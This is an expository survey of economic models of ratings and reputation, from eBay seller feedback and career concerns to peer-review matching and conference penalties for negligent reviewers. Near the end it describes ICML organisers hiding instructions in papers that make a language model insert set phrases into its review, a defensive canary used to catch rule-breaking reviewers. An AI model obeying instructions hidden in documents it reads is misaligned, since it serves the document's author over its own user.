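If the platform counts silence as praise, it makes no difference how many satisfied buyers report. A seller who works then gets a negative 5% of the time and one who shirks 50%. Both rates have halved, so a seller who shirks is still ten times as likely to get one. The penalty for each negative has to double, but a seller who works gets half as many, so the loss stays at 0.11c.

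If a missing rating counts as a negative, a seller who works gets a negative 55% of the time and one who shirks always gets one. Shirking now less than doubles the chance of a negative, so the loss rises to 1.22c, most of what the seller could have earned.

The platform can also leave a seller's record unchanged when a buyer gives no feedback. Dellarocas shows that this works as well as counting silence as praise if satisfied and dissatisfied buyers are equally likely to report, and worse otherwise. A seller with a clean record works to avoid complaints, while one with a record full of complaints works to earn the praise that will replace them. When praise and complaints arrive at different rates, the same penalty cannot motivate both sellers without waste.

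Counting silence as praise is therefore the best of these policies, but it requires a higher margin. If only half of dissatisfied buyers complain, the minimum w doubles, to about 2.5c when buyers see only the latest report. At w = 1.5c that rating would no longer induce effort, because a negative report would have to cost the seller 2.2c and the price can fall by at most 1.35c. The calculation also takes the share of silent buyers as given, without considering why they stay silent or whether the policy would change that share.

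eBay ignored silent sales, and Dellarocas suggested that it award a positive by default. He also used the model to defend eBay against the suspicion that its ratings were too favorable to mean anything. Resnick and Zeckhauser had found that fewer than 1% of buyers' ratings in a sample of 36,233 sales were negative or neutral, and that about half of sales got no rating. Dellarocas assumed that 1% of honest sales go wrong and that half of buyers stay silent, and calculated that at most 0.98% of ratings would then be negative, because sellers would nearly always work.

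The match is weaker than it looks. The 0.98% counts silent sales as positives, so negatives could be up to about 2% of the ratings buyers actually leave. The result also depends heavily on the 1%, which Dellarocas assumed as plausible but did not measure. His calculation shows that a working system could produce very few negatives, but a system in which unhappy buyers are afraid to complain could do the same, and he did not rule that out.

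### What the rating predicts

Every seller in this model has the same ability, and everyone knows it, so a rating contains no information about ability. It still predicts what the next buyer will get. If buyers see only the latest report, a seller with a positive report always works and delivers a good item 90% of the time. A seller with a negative report works about 18% of the time and delivers a good item 16% of the time. An outside observer comparing the two groups might conclude that the sellers with positive reports were more competent.

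Ratings predict sellers' effort only because everyone expects them to. In the equilibrium where no seller ever exerts effort, the platform collects the same kinds of reports about the same sellers, but their ratings predict nothing.

These expectations may also be fragile. When the platform shows only the latest report, the next report will replace it whatever it was, so a seller with a negative and a seller with a positive have the same amount to gain from working. They can behave differently only because both are indifferent between working and shirking. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 14*, presents a general objection to such equilibria, which applies when people's payoffs vary slightly for reasons only they know. Suppose the seller finds effort slightly harder on some days than on others. The seller then works on the easier days and shirks on the harder ones, whatever the current rating. Buyers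 therefore have no reason to bid more after a positive, so the seller gains nothing from earning one and stops working altogether.

Bhaskar and Thomas (2018), in *Community Enforcement of Trust*, require cooperation to survive small variations like these. In their lending model from the previous section, cooperation does not survive when the record shows how long ago a borrower defaulted, but it can when the record hides this. Dellarocas's longer windows similarly hide the order of reports. An old negative report may remain in the window after the next report arrives, so it can still affect how much the seller gains by working. The argument against using only the latest rating therefore does not directly apply to longer windows.

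## Ratings as evidence about ability, and why their effect on effort fades

When everyone knows a seller's ability, the seller works only because a bad report would bring worse treatment. When ability is hidden, the seller also works to appear skilled, because buyers take good results as a sign of skill and pay more for the seller's later work, even if nobody means to reward or punish anyone. But after enough reports, one more hardly changes buyers' opinion of the seller's skill, so this second reason to work fades.

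### Working to look able

Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, studied a manager whose ability nobody knows at first, including the manager. In each period,

**output = ability + effort + noise.**

Employers see the manager's output but not how much of it comes from ability or effort. They compete for the manager, so they pay what they expect the manager to produce, which is their current estimate of ability plus the effort they expect. They set the pay in advance, and no contract ties it to output, but good output raises later pay because it raises their estimate of ability. This gives the manager a reason to work hard, which economists call career concerns.

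Employers understand the motive, so they estimate how much effort the manager will make and subtract its contribution to output before judging ability. In equilibrium their estimate is correct, so the effort doesn't inflate their view of the manager's ability. The manager still has a reason to keep working hard, because employers would otherwise subtract the expected effort anyway and mistake the shortfall in output for a lack of ability.

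Suppose that ability and noise both have a variance of 1, that effort a costs a²/2, and that the manager looks ahead only to next period's pay. Before employers have seen any output, they attribute half of any surprise to ability, since ability and noise vary equally. One more unit of effort then raises next period's pay by 1/2. After n outputs, a new one gets a weight of only 1/(n + 2) in the estimate. The manager works until the cost of a little more effort, which is a, equals the discounted gain:

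**a = δ/(n + 2).**

With δ = 0.9, effort is 0.45 in the first period, 0.30 in the second and 0.225 in the third. A new manager who made no effort would save about 0.10, but next period's pay would fall by 0.225, a loss worth 0.20 today.

The fraction 1/(n + 2) is also the variance of the error that remains in the employers' estimate after the new output, so effort in this example is δ times that variance. The estimate is sound because managers with equally long records all make the same effort and employers subtract the right amount. A rating of this kind both informs employers about ability and motivates effort, but it motivates less effort as the estimate becomes more accurate.

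Managers who care about all their future pay work harder, because one good output raises every later estimate a little. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, gives the correct condition for them. Holmstrom's original formula also counted an effect on the current period's pay, which employers have already set. In the example, the corrected version is a = δ/(n + 2) + δ²/(n + 3) + δ³/(n + 4) and so on, which gives:

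| Outputs already seen | Effort if only next period's pay matters | Effort if all future pay matters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.08 | 0.53 |

The efficient level of effort is 1, where the burden of a little more effort on the manager equals the value of what it produces. Far-sighted managers work harder than this at the start of their careers and less hard from the fourth period on.

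Effort persists if ability keeps changing, because old outputs become outdated evidence. If the random changes in ability each period have a tenth of the variance of the noise, a far-sighted manager's effort settles at about 0.71. If they have a hundredth of the noise variance, it settles at about 0.46. Effort stays below 1 however fast ability changes, because the rewards always come after the manager has made the effort.

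### Imitating a seller who never cheats

People can also work to look honest. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, illustrate this with a firm that meets a new customer every period. The firm chooses high or low effort, and the customer orders a customized or standard product without seeing that choice. On a customized order, the firm earns 2 with high effort and 3 with low effort. On a standard order, it earns 0 with high effort and 1 with low effort. Customers prefer the customized product only if they think high effort is more likely than low. Low effort always earns the firm 1 more, so in a single meeting the customer expects it and orders the standard product, and the firm earns 1.

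Suppose that everyone can see past effort and that customers think there is a 1% chance that the firm is a commitment type that always works. An ordinary firm can imitate the commitment type. A customer orders the standard product only if they think the chance of high effort is 50% or less, so each time the firm works for such a customer, the probability that it is the commitment type at least doubles. Six doublings raise it from 1% to 64%, and from then on every customer trusts the firm. A firm that imitates therefore faces at most six distrustful customers. With δ = 0.99, the firm earns a discounted average of at least 1.88 per period in any equilibrium, because it can always choose to imitate.

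Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, proved that a guarantee of this kind survives imperfect monitoring. As the firm becomes more patient, its payoff approaches what it could earn by publicly committing itself. Noise only slows the process. If two-thirds of reports are good when the firm works and one-third when it shirks, each surprise carries less information. By the formula Mailath and Samuelson use, the firm may then face up to about 81 distrustful customers on average instead of six. The guarantee is still about 1.84 if δ is 0.999.

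This is a large gain, because reports this noisy could not support any effort if customers were sure the firm was ordinary. The loss from punishing bad luck, αc/(β − α) in the previous section, equals 1 here, which is all the firm could gain from being trusted. The firm avoids most of this loss if customers see a 1% chance that it is not ordinary.

Independent information about the firm weakens the effect. Mailath and Samuelson report an analysis by Ju Hu in which customers see the firm's past effort and, each period, the result of a separate test of its type. The payoff guaranteed to a very patient ordinary firm falls from 2 to about 1.77 if the test is right 60% of the time. If the test is right 70% of the time, it falls to about 1.02, hardly more than the firm would earn with no reputation.

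### Why the reputation wears off

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that reputations of this kind cannot last when monitoring is imperfect. If the firm is in fact ordinary, customers eventually become certain of it, in every equilibrium and at any level of patience. The theorem requires that any report can follow any effort, that a long enough run of reports reveals how hard the firm works, and that an ordinary firm would gain by cheating customers who trusted it completely. The proof runs by contradiction:

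1. Customers' belief that the firm is the commitment type must settle down in the end, because a belief that follows Bayes' rule cannot keep making large swings forever.
2. Suppose it settles above zero although the firm is ordinary. The reports must then have stopped separating the two types, so customers must expect an ordinary firm to work as hard as the commitment type.
3. Customers who expect this trust the firm, and for a long time no likely or unlikely run of reports changes their minds.
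4. The firm sees every report that customers see and also knows its own past effort, so it can work out that their trust is secure.
5. Shirking then brings a gain today and no cost until a date so distant that discounting makes it negligible. The firm shirks. Customers can follow this reasoning too, so they cannot expect the firm to work as hard as the commitment type, which contradicts step 2.

The firm loses its reputation through many small lapses. Suppose the reports are as noisy as before, and customers think the firm is equally likely to be either type and expect an ordinary firm to shirk one time in ten. A good report raises the probability of the commitment type from 50% to 51.3%, and a bad one lowers it to 47.6%, so a single lapse does little damage to the firm's reputation. But after an ordinary firm has served 1,000 customers and shirked at this rate, the odds are typically about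 12 to 1 against its being the commitment type.

With perfect monitoring, a reputation can last forever, because the first lapse would expose the firm and end all trust.

The theorem is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee, which concerns the firm's payoff as seen from the start, because a patient firm can earn a great deal before its reputation runs out. As customers' belief in the commitment type falls, the firm needs ever more patience for the guarantee to hold. With δ = 0.999 and the same reports, the guarantee drops below 1 once customers think the chance of a commitment type is below about one in two trillion. Starting from 1%, a firm that shirked one time in ten would reach that point after roughly 10,000 customers. The guarantee is only a lower limit, so trust could collapse sooner or survive longer, but the figure suggests that the problem is more serious for a large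 platform's biggest sellers than for someone who sells a few items a month.

Cripps and colleagues argue that the distant future still matters. An observer often cannot tell how old a relationship is, and anyone concerned with the whole market cares about late customers as much as early ones. In this game, a customer gets 3 from trusting a hard-working firm and 1 from ordering the standard product from a firm that shirks. Mailath and Samuelson describe equilibria in which the firm initially expects a payoff of more than 1.75 per period but almost certainly ends up shirking forever.

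### Hiding part of the history

Cripps and colleagues concluded that a model of lasting reputation needs something that keeps renewing buyers' doubts about the seller. A platform can do this by showing buyers less information. In *Sustainable Reputations with Rating Systems* (Ekmekci, 2010), a platform sees every report but shows buyers only the seller's current rating, which is one of a finite number. If the seller might be a commitment type, the platform can design the ratings so that, in some equilibrium, a patient seller earns nearly the full value of commitment after every history, and the incentive does not fade.

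Suppose a rating system has nine levels. A good report moves the seller up one level and a bad report moves the seller down one, with the same noisy reports as before. In the long run, a commitment type has the top rating about half the time, and a seller who always shirks has it about once in 500 periods. If 1% of sellers are commitment types and all the others shirk, 72% of sellers with the top rating are commitment types. This share is the same after ten thousand sales as after a million, because the ratings have already reached their long-run frequencies. Someone who could read a seller's complete history would have worked out its type long before the ten-thousandth sale.

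These figures don't describe an equilibrium, because ordinary sellers would start working to reach a rating that buyers trust. In Ekmekci's equilibrium, as Mailath and Samuelson describe it, buyers trust sellers with high ratings but not those with low ratings, and the threat of a low rating motivates effort. A buyer who sees a high rating cannot tell whether the seller is a commitment type or an ordinary seller who has so far escaped punishment.

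Ekmekci also proved that hiding reports cannot raise the seller's best payoff if buyers know the seller is ordinary. Such buyers trust even the most valuable rating only if the seller is willing to work while holding it. The seller therefore bears the same loss from bad luck as in the previous section, whatever the platform hides.

This argument fails if the seller might be a commitment type. Buyers can then trust the best rating even if ordinary sellers shirk once they have it, as long as enough of the sellers who hold it are commitment types. The platform can therefore reward lower-rated sellers with the chance to reach that rating, instead of relying on punishment alone. Ekmekci also constructed other finite rating systems that make almost all buyers better off and the seller worse off.

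Short records can also keep customers uncertain about a firm's type. Mailath and Samuelson present a simple version of a model by Qingmin Liu in which each customer sees only what the firm did in the previous period. Suppose half of all firms are commitment types. In the equilibrium they construct, an ordinary firm shirks whenever its record is good and works half the time when its record is bad. Customers always trust a good record. With δ = 0.9, they trust a bad one 44% of the time, which is just enough to make the firm willing either to work or to shirk.

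An ordinary firm then works in one period out of three, forever. In Dellarocas's model of sellers with known ability, a clean record meant the seller would work, but here an ordinary firm uses a good record to cheat the next customer. A good record is still a favorable sign, because in the long run 75% of the firms that have one are commitment types.

Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz extended the idea to records that cover the last K periods. An ordinary firm that has lost its reputation works some of the time until it happens to complete K good periods in a row, and then cheats immediately. If K is large enough, a very patient firm earns nearly the full value of commitment after any history. Its customers get good service only part of the time, so a permanent reputation does not guarantee steady effort.

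### Sellers who may have changed

Doubt returns without any action by the platform if customers think a different person may now be running the business. In *Impermanent types and permanent reputations* (Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, 2012), there is a small chance each period that a new firm, drawn from the original pool, replaces the current one without customers noticing. Customers can therefore never rule out that a commitment type has just taken over, however bad the record.

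Suppose the chance of replacement is 0.1% per period and 1% of new firms are commitment types. The probability customers assign to a commitment type then never falls below one in 100,000. With δ = 0.999 and the same noisy reports, the formula in Mailath and Samuelson's survey implies that an ordinary firm earns at least about 1.56 on average after any history, compared with 1 without a reputation. If the chance of replacement is 5% per period, this guarantee disappears because past reports are too weak as evidence about whoever is in charge now.

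### What a permanent record costs

All these remedies give up some information to preserve effort. In the example based on Holmstrom's model, if employers see only the latest K outputs, a manager who cares only about next period's pay makes an effort of δ/(K + 1) in every later period, and the employers' estimate has an error variance of 1/(K + 1). If they see one output, effort stays at 0.45 and the error variance at 0.5. If they see nine, effort is 0.09 and the error variance is 0.1. A complete and permanent record brings both toward zero, which helps someone choosing the ablest manager but harms someone who depends on the manager's effort. Very short records are less effective for managers who look further ahead, because each output affects their pay for only a few periods.

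A permanent record helps people learn about quality only as long as they keep dealing with those who have bad records. In *Memory and Markets*, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2021) study a market in which sellers' quality changes at random over time and effort plays no part. Suppose a good product is worth 2 to buyers, a bad one is worth nothing, supplying either costs 1, and 40% of sellers are good at any moment. A seller picked at random offers an expected value of 0.8, which is less than the cost. After a bad report, the chance that the seller has become good again slowly rises toward 40% but never exceeds it, so nobody buys from that seller again and no new report can show an improvement. Every good seller turns bad at some point and, if still trading, gets a bad report, so trade eventually stops altogether when records are permanent.

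One more purchase from such a seller would produce a report that helped later buyers, but the buyer who took the risk would not benefit from it. The platform can encourage these trials by deleting good and bad reports at different speeds. In the example, buyers will try sellers without a record only if at least half of them are good. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo therefore recommend keeping bad reports for a long time, so that poor sellers stay out of the group without records, and deleting good reports quickly, so that good sellers return to it.

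Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's advice is the reverse of what Elul and Gottardi proposed for credit markets in 2015. Under that proposal, lenders would forget defaults and remember repayments forever. Elul and Gottardi were concerned with how a record affects borrowers' effort, whereas Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo were concerned with whether anyone gives a seller another chance. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo find that their policy still works when sellers can affect their quality through effort, though under narrower conditions. So neither rule is right for every market, and a platform would need to know which problem it has.

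Long records can also encourage the wrong conduct. Imagine a town where 30% of mechanics replace every engine they see, while the rest are honest and would prefer to replace only the half that need it. Customers see which repair a mechanic chose but not which one the car needed. When an honest mechanic replaces an engine, customers raise their estimate of the chance that the mechanic is dishonest from 30% to 46%, while a tune-up proves that the mechanic is honest. If 46% is enough to drive customers away, an honest mechanic will do a tune-up even on a car that needs a new engine. Customers who foresee this have little reason to hire any mechanic, even though most are honest.

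Ely and Välimäki showed in 2003 that a market for experts can break down in this way when records are unlimited. In *Bad reputation with simple rating systems* (2023), Lorecchio and Monte found that ratings with finite memory help prevent the breakdown and produce better results than either a complete record or none.

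## Matching people by rating so that effort and accuracy go together

The remedies in the previous section keep people working by hiding or deleting part of their record. Xiao, Dörfler and van der Schaar (2014), in *Incentive Design in Peer Review*, propose keeping the record accurate and using it to decide who reviews whose work. Their examples are large online courses, in which students grade each other's assignments, and academic publishing, in which researchers review each other's papers. Both groups want careful reviews of their own work but would rather not spend much time reviewing anyone else's, which creates moral hazard. There is also adverse selection, because people differ in how well they can review and the organizer cannot see this in advance. Xiao and colleagues present their scheme as the first to solve both problems together in peer review.

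### One round of reviewing

Everyone in the model both submits work and reviews it. Each person has a rating θ, which summarizes the quality of the reviews they have written and has nothing to do with the quality of their own submissions. A round goes as follows:

1. The organizer tells people their own ratings and publishes a list of all the ratings in use, without names.
2. Everyone submits a piece of work, and the matching rule chooses its reviewer.
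3. Each reviewer chooses how much effort to make. Delivered quality, q, depends on the reviewer's effort and ability.
4. The author benefits from the review and reports its quality to the organizer. The model assumes that this report is accurate.
5. The organizer changes the reviewer's rating to **(1 − μ)θ + μq**.

The step size μ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest report. Each review changes the rating unless the rating already equals the quality delivered. With μ = 0.3, a reviewer rated 0.5 who delivers a review of quality 0.8 moves to 0.59. If the reviewer keeps delivering 0.8, each review closes 30% of the remaining gap, and after five reviews 17% of the original gap is left.

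An equilibrium requires that nobody wants to change their effort, every rating equals the quality its holder delivers, and everyone correctly forecasts their own future payoff. People know too little about the others to work out the best plan, so they make these forecasts with a rule of thumb. They assume that everyone else's rating will stay the same and that their own future payoff rises linearly with the benefit they expect from their next review.

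### Why the author's rating has to count

If the matching rule ignores the author's rating, the model's only equilibrium is one where everyone makes zero effort. A careful reviewer and a lazy one can expect equally good reviews of their next submission, so D is zero in the incentive condition from the first section.

Random matching does not have this effect in the label schemes described earlier, because people there see a partner's label and refuse to help those with bad ones. Reviewers in this model don't know whose work they have or how the author is rated, so they cannot adjust their effort to the author, and people can be rewarded or punished only through the matching rule. Xiao and colleagues use the result to argue that older schemes with random matching are inefficient, but their setting removes the means of punishment those schemes rely on. The setting still makes sense for peer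 review, which is often anonymous and where no editor would want reviewers to do worse work for authors with poor ratings.

### Four authors and their reviewers

Under the baseline matching rule, an author who shares a rating with other people gets a reviewer from among them. An author with a rating of their own gets one of the two nearest ratings, and the nearer one is more likely. With ratings of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the rule works out like this:

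| Author's rating | Reviewer's rating | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 for certain | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 (40%) or 0.4 (60%) | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 (50%) or 0.2 (50%) | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 (50%) or no review (50%) | 0.2 |

The author rated 0.6 has a (0.6 − 0.4)/(0.9 − 0.4) = 0.4 chance of getting the best reviewer, so the average is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6. If the author's rating rises to 0.7, that chance rises to 60% and the average to 0.7. Everyone below the top therefore receives reviews as good, on average, as the ones they write. The organizer can apply the rule without knowing people's abilities or how burdensome they find reviewing.

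The top-rated author, by contrast, gets the same reviewer, rated 0.6, whether the author's rating climbs from 0.9 to 1.0, slips to 0.7, or falls to 0.6, where the author would share a rating with someone. An author alone at the top therefore gains nothing from the extra effort and will let the rating fall.

### The starting rating as a ceiling

An organizer who knows nothing about the newcomers will probably give them all the same starting rating. Anyone who then does better becomes the only person with a higher rating and still gets a reviewer with the starting rating. Anyone who does worse risks getting no review. Xiao and colleagues prove that if the starting rating is low enough, everyone stays at that rating, making just enough effort to deliver the quality it represents.

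The paper's simulation gives an idea of how serious this is. Effort e lowers a person's payoff by e², delivered quality is ability times effort, and a review of quality q is worth 2q − q² to the author. There are ten types of people, with abilities from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2, and δ is 0.8. With μ = 0.3, all ten types stay together only if the starting rating is just under 0.01 or lower, because anything higher demands too much effort from the least able. Abler types stay at much higher starting ratings. Eight of the ten types stay if everyone starts at 0.2, and six stay if everyone starts at 0.5, although delivering that quality takes the ablest of the six only half as much effort as the least able of the six.

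The more able people would gain by raising their ratings together. At a rating of 0.5, a person with an ability of 2 gets a payoff of about 0.69 per period. If all 100 people with this ability delivered 0.8 instead, they would review each other's work and get 0.80 each, and none would then want to go back. But none of them will go first, because each assumes the others' ratings won't change.

Xiao and colleagues therefore advise organizers to give everyone a high enough starting rating. This conflicts with Dellarocas's finding that newcomers should start with the worst rating if people can easily change identities. So a high starting rating suits a university course with enrolled students better than an open website.

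### When the ratings settle, and in what order

The convergence theorem applies to any matching rule that meets two conditions. The benefit a person expects from their next review must rise with their own rating, but by less and less, and everyone must expect the same fixed amount of reviewing. If the step size is also small enough, the ratings settle at an equilibrium from any starting point. The rising benefit gives people a reason to work, and the diminishing returns keep them from changing their effort sharply when ratings move a little. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the ratings reach, and as the starting ratings show, some are much better than others.

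The baseline rule fails the second condition in the example with four authors, because the reviewer rated 0.6 expects to review one and a half pieces of work per round and the one rated 0.2 expects to review half a piece. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by assuming that there are at least two people of each type. People of the same type who start with the same rating make the same choices, so everyone always shares a rating with someone and reviews exactly one piece of work. The lotteries in the table then never take place, and serve only as a threat of what would happen to someone who fell behind.

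This arrangement pairs good reviewers with each other and poor reviewers with each other. If all authors value reviews the same way, the total benefit from a given set of reviews is the same whoever gets them, so the pairing only affects how the benefit is shared. But a conference also uses reviews to choose papers, and it would judge the papers of poor reviewers least accurately.

According to the ranking theorem, if everyone starts with the same rating, a more capable person never has a lower rating than a less capable one, even before the ratings settle. To count as more capable, a person must deliver more at every level of effort, value reviews at least as highly, and gain at least as much from extra effort relative to its burden. That last comparison also depends on patience and faith in the rating system, so the theorem doesn't rank an able but impatient reviewer against a patient one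 of modest ability. It also allows ties, such as the one among the six types at 0.5.

Strictly speaking, the ratings reveal the quality people deliver, although Xiao and colleagues say they reveal people's true capabilities. People who are tied can differ a good deal in ability.

### Harsher matching and the cost to reviewers

The simulation had 1,000 people, 100 of each type. Under matching rules that ignore the author's rating, everyone's effort and rating stayed at zero. Under the baseline rule, ratings settled when the step size μ was 0.1 or 0.3. They settled at higher levels when μ was 0.3, because a good review then raises the next rating more. When μ was 0.5, ratings never settled, and those of the least able people kept swinging.

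The simulation also compared two ways of making the rule more or less demanding. One shifts the odds between an author's two neighbors. With a bonus of 0.1, the author rated 0.6 in the table would get the best reviewer 46% of the time instead of 40%. The other can match an author with reviewers beyond the nearest neighbors. If the ratings were 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the author rated 0.6 would normally have equal chances of a reviewer rated 0.8 and one rated 0.4. The harshest punishment in this variant replaces the reviewer rated 0.4 with the one rated 0.2. Both the bonus and the punishment increase what a person gains from a slightly better rating. Xiao and colleagues prove that some amount of either makes possible an equilibrium in which everyone's rating is higher than under the baseline rule.

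They measured the total quality of reviews and also welfare, which is the total benefit to authors minus the total cost to reviewers. They don't explain the units, so only the comparisons mean anything:

| Matching rule | Total quality | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.29 | 1.44 |
| Odds shifted up (bonus of 0.1) | 1.36 | 1.46 |
| Odds shifted down (penalty of 0.05) | 0.96 | 1.59 |
| Harshest long-range punishment | 1.40 | 1.35 |
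| Long-range reward and punishment, half strength each | 1.28 | 1.57 |

The harshest rule raises quality by about 9% over the baseline but lowers welfare by about 6%, because the extra effort burdens reviewers more than it benefits authors. Welfare is highest under a rule that reduces quality by a quarter. Xiao and colleagues aim for the highest quality and argue that an organizer may not care about the burden on reviewers, but one who depends on volunteers probably has to. The last rule in the table looks like the best compromise, since quality is almost as high as in the baseline and welfare is close to its highest level.

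### How much depends on what reviewers believe

A person using the rule of thumb forecasts their payoff by multiplying the benefit they expect from their next review by a fixed number, λ, and adding a constant. λ measures how much they think a better rating will help them. The constant adjusts until the forecast matches the payoff they receive. In equilibrium, people must therefore be right about their total payoff but can be wrong about how much effort would change it. Someone who greatly overestimates the value of a good rating will never see their forecast fail, because the constant offsets the error.

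If other people's ratings stay fixed, even a permanent improvement in a person's rating would give an accurate λ of only 1, because future payoffs in the model are averages per period. Improvements fade as later reviews gradually replace the one that caused them, so with δ = 0.8 and μ = 0.3, the accurate λ is about 0.45. In the simulation, λ runs from 0.2 for the least able type to 2.0 for the ablest. Eight of the ten types overestimate what a better rating will bring, the ablest by a factor of more than four. With an accurate λ, a person with an ability of 1 who started with a rating of 0.5 would let it slip instead of keeping it there.

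The simulation also makes it easier for ratings to separate people by ability, because it gives abler types more faith in the system (λ). For anyone not at a shared rating, delivered quality is proportional to λ times the square of ability, other things being equal. If everyone had the same λ, a person with twice the ability would deliver four times the quality. In the simulation, that person also has twice the λ and so delivers eight times the quality. If faith didn't rise with ability, a less able person could be rated above an abler one. For example, a skeptical reviewer with an ability of 1 and a λ of 0.2 would deliver lower quality than a believer with an ability of 0.6 and a λ of 1.

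The advice to choose the largest step that still lets ratings settle also depends on the rule of thumb. If λ is fixed, tripling μ triples the motive to work. But a person who looked further ahead would notice that a larger step also makes the next few reviews erase the effect of today's good work faster. With δ = 0.8, raising μ from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the total discounted effect of one review on later ratings from 0.29 to 0.55, which is less than double. With δ = 0.99, the effect rises only from 0.91 to 0.97.

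A larger step μ also makes ratings less accurate if reports contain random errors. The standard deviation of a rating around its true value is 23% of that of a single report when μ = 0.1, and 42% when μ = 0.3. Random errors would also give different ratings to people who would otherwise share one, which would make workloads unequal unless the organizer rounded ratings into bands.

Xiao and colleagues leave inaccurate reports to later work, but suggest that a course could get accurate ones by comparing the grades students give with the correct answers. Reviews of research papers have no correct answers to compare against, and an author whose paper deserved a harsh review may well call the review bad. In an interview published by AIhub (2025), the researcher Jaeho Kim proposed a partial remedy. Authors would see only a review's summary, strengths and questions, and say whether the reviewer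 had understood the paper, before seeing the weaknesses and the score. A later section discusses whether people can be induced to report honestly when nobody can check the truth.

### What conferences have tried

Large conferences on machine learning and related fields have many of the problems in the model. In 2025, NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 21,575 submissions and needed 20,518 reviewers. That year, several conferences began to make decisions on researchers' papers depend partly on how those researchers reviewed. The main penalty for poor reviewing is desk rejection, in which the organizers reject the reviewer's own paper without regard to its scientific merit. None of the conferences' rules assigns better reviewers to authors who review well.

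In 2025, the computer vision conference CVPR told authors that its program chairs could reject the papers of any reviewer flagged as "highly irresponsible" by an area chair, who supervises the reviewing of a group of papers. CVPR rejected 19 papers that it would otherwise have accepted, according to ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025). NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the chairs reversed 11 decisions because a co-author had been grossly negligent. The program chairs of EMNLP, a conference on language processing, punished only reviewers who had at least three papers to review, submitted no reviews and gave no notice. This led to 82 rejections, according to a decision letter quoted in a CSPaper forum post. At ICML 2026, another large machine learning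 conference, the chairs rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had used a language model after agreeing not to, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026).

| Conference | Reason for rejection | Papers | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR 2025 | Missing or very poor reviews | 19 | 0.15% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Gross negligence | 11 | 0.05% |
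| EMNLP 2025 | No reviews submitted, no notice given | 82 | 1.0% |
| ICML 2026 | Forbidden use of a language model | 497 | about 2% |

Losing a paper is a severe penalty, but a reviewer's incentive to work also depends on how much shirking raises the chance of that penalty. EMNLP's chairs judged only 69 of 13,048 reviewers highly irresponsible, about one in 190. Under their criteria, a reviewer who submitted three careless paragraphs on time faced no risk, and so had no reason to write a better review because of the threat. Zhong (2026), in *Position*, argues that desk rejection is too harsh for anything except blatant breaches that leave clear evidence, whereas most bad reviews have subtler faults, such as a stock complaint that a paper "needs more experiments". He calls for smaller penalties in proportion to the fault.

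The only before-and-after figures on quality come from CVPR. Ramos reports in *CVPR 2025 Insights #1*, a company blog post about the conference's opening session, that the share of reviews rated "below expectations" fell from 9% before the reforms to 6% after them. The threat of rejection may have helped, but CVPR also began requiring authors to review that year and tripled the share of reviewers who received awards. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell which change mattered. Bad reviews remained far more common than punishment. With 13,008 submissions and at least three reviews each, 6% is roughly 2,300 reviews, or more than 100 for every paper rejected as punishment.

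The penalty also affects authors unequally. CVPR accepted 22% of submissions, and an author whose paper would have been rejected anyway loses nothing, while co-authors who did their own reviewing on time can lose a great deal. Some of those affected at EMNLP asked to remove the offending reviewer from the author list, but the chairs refused because this would have broken the rules on authorship. ACL Rolling Review, which organizes reviewing for several language conferences, hopes the threat will make authors check that everyone on their team submits reviews. Rejecting good papers to discipline reviewers also makes acceptance a worse guide to paper quality. The effect is small so far, since the papers that CVPR and NeurIPS rejected for this reason amount to less than 1% of those they accepted.

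ICML's penalty rested on much better evidence. The organizers hid instructions in each submitted file that told a language model to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. They found 795 such reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use these models, and a person checked every case. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of any false accusation at 0.0001. The method mostly catches people who paste a paper into a model and copy its answer. Word of it also spread during the review period. The method shows only whether reviewers kept their promise. The chairs said they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews, and a careless review written by hand would have passed.

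NeurIPS used a milder penalty against lateness. *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025*, by Koniusz, Chen and colleagues, describes a rule under which reviewers who miss the deadline, and their co-authors, cannot see the reviews of their own papers until the missing reviews are in. At worst, they lose the first five days of the period for replying to reviewers. Like a worse match in the model of Xiao and colleagues, this penalty affects the reviews a person receives. It is also small enough to apply to every late reviewer, and it ends as soon as the person does the work. But it rewards only punctuality, which a computer can record without anyone's judgment. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) calls the trial a success and announces its extension to area chairs, but gives no figures on lateness. ACL Rolling Review adopted a similar rule in its *Announcement for authors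 and reviewers submitting to January ARR* (2025).

Some conferences also offer rewards. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues promised free registration to the top 25% of reviewers. A prize like this depends on quality, but it mainly motivates people who think they are close to the cutoff, and it gives the best reviewer the same reward as one who barely qualifies.

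Zhong would replace such prizes with points that researchers could earn at one conference and spend at another. In his illustration, an ordinary review earns 1 point, an emergency review earns 2, and recognition as an outstanding reviewer adds 3. Five points would let someone skip a review assignment, 50 would buy an additional expert reviewer for a disputed paper, and 100 would buy free registration. Buying an additional reviewer comes close to matching by rating, since people who do more for others get better reviews. But a person who writes four ordinary reviews per conference would need 13 conferences to earn enough points for one. A points balance is also a poor rating, because it mostly reflects how much a person has reviewed and falls whenever they spend. An excellent reviewer who has just spent 50 points may have a lower balance than a mediocre one who has been saving.

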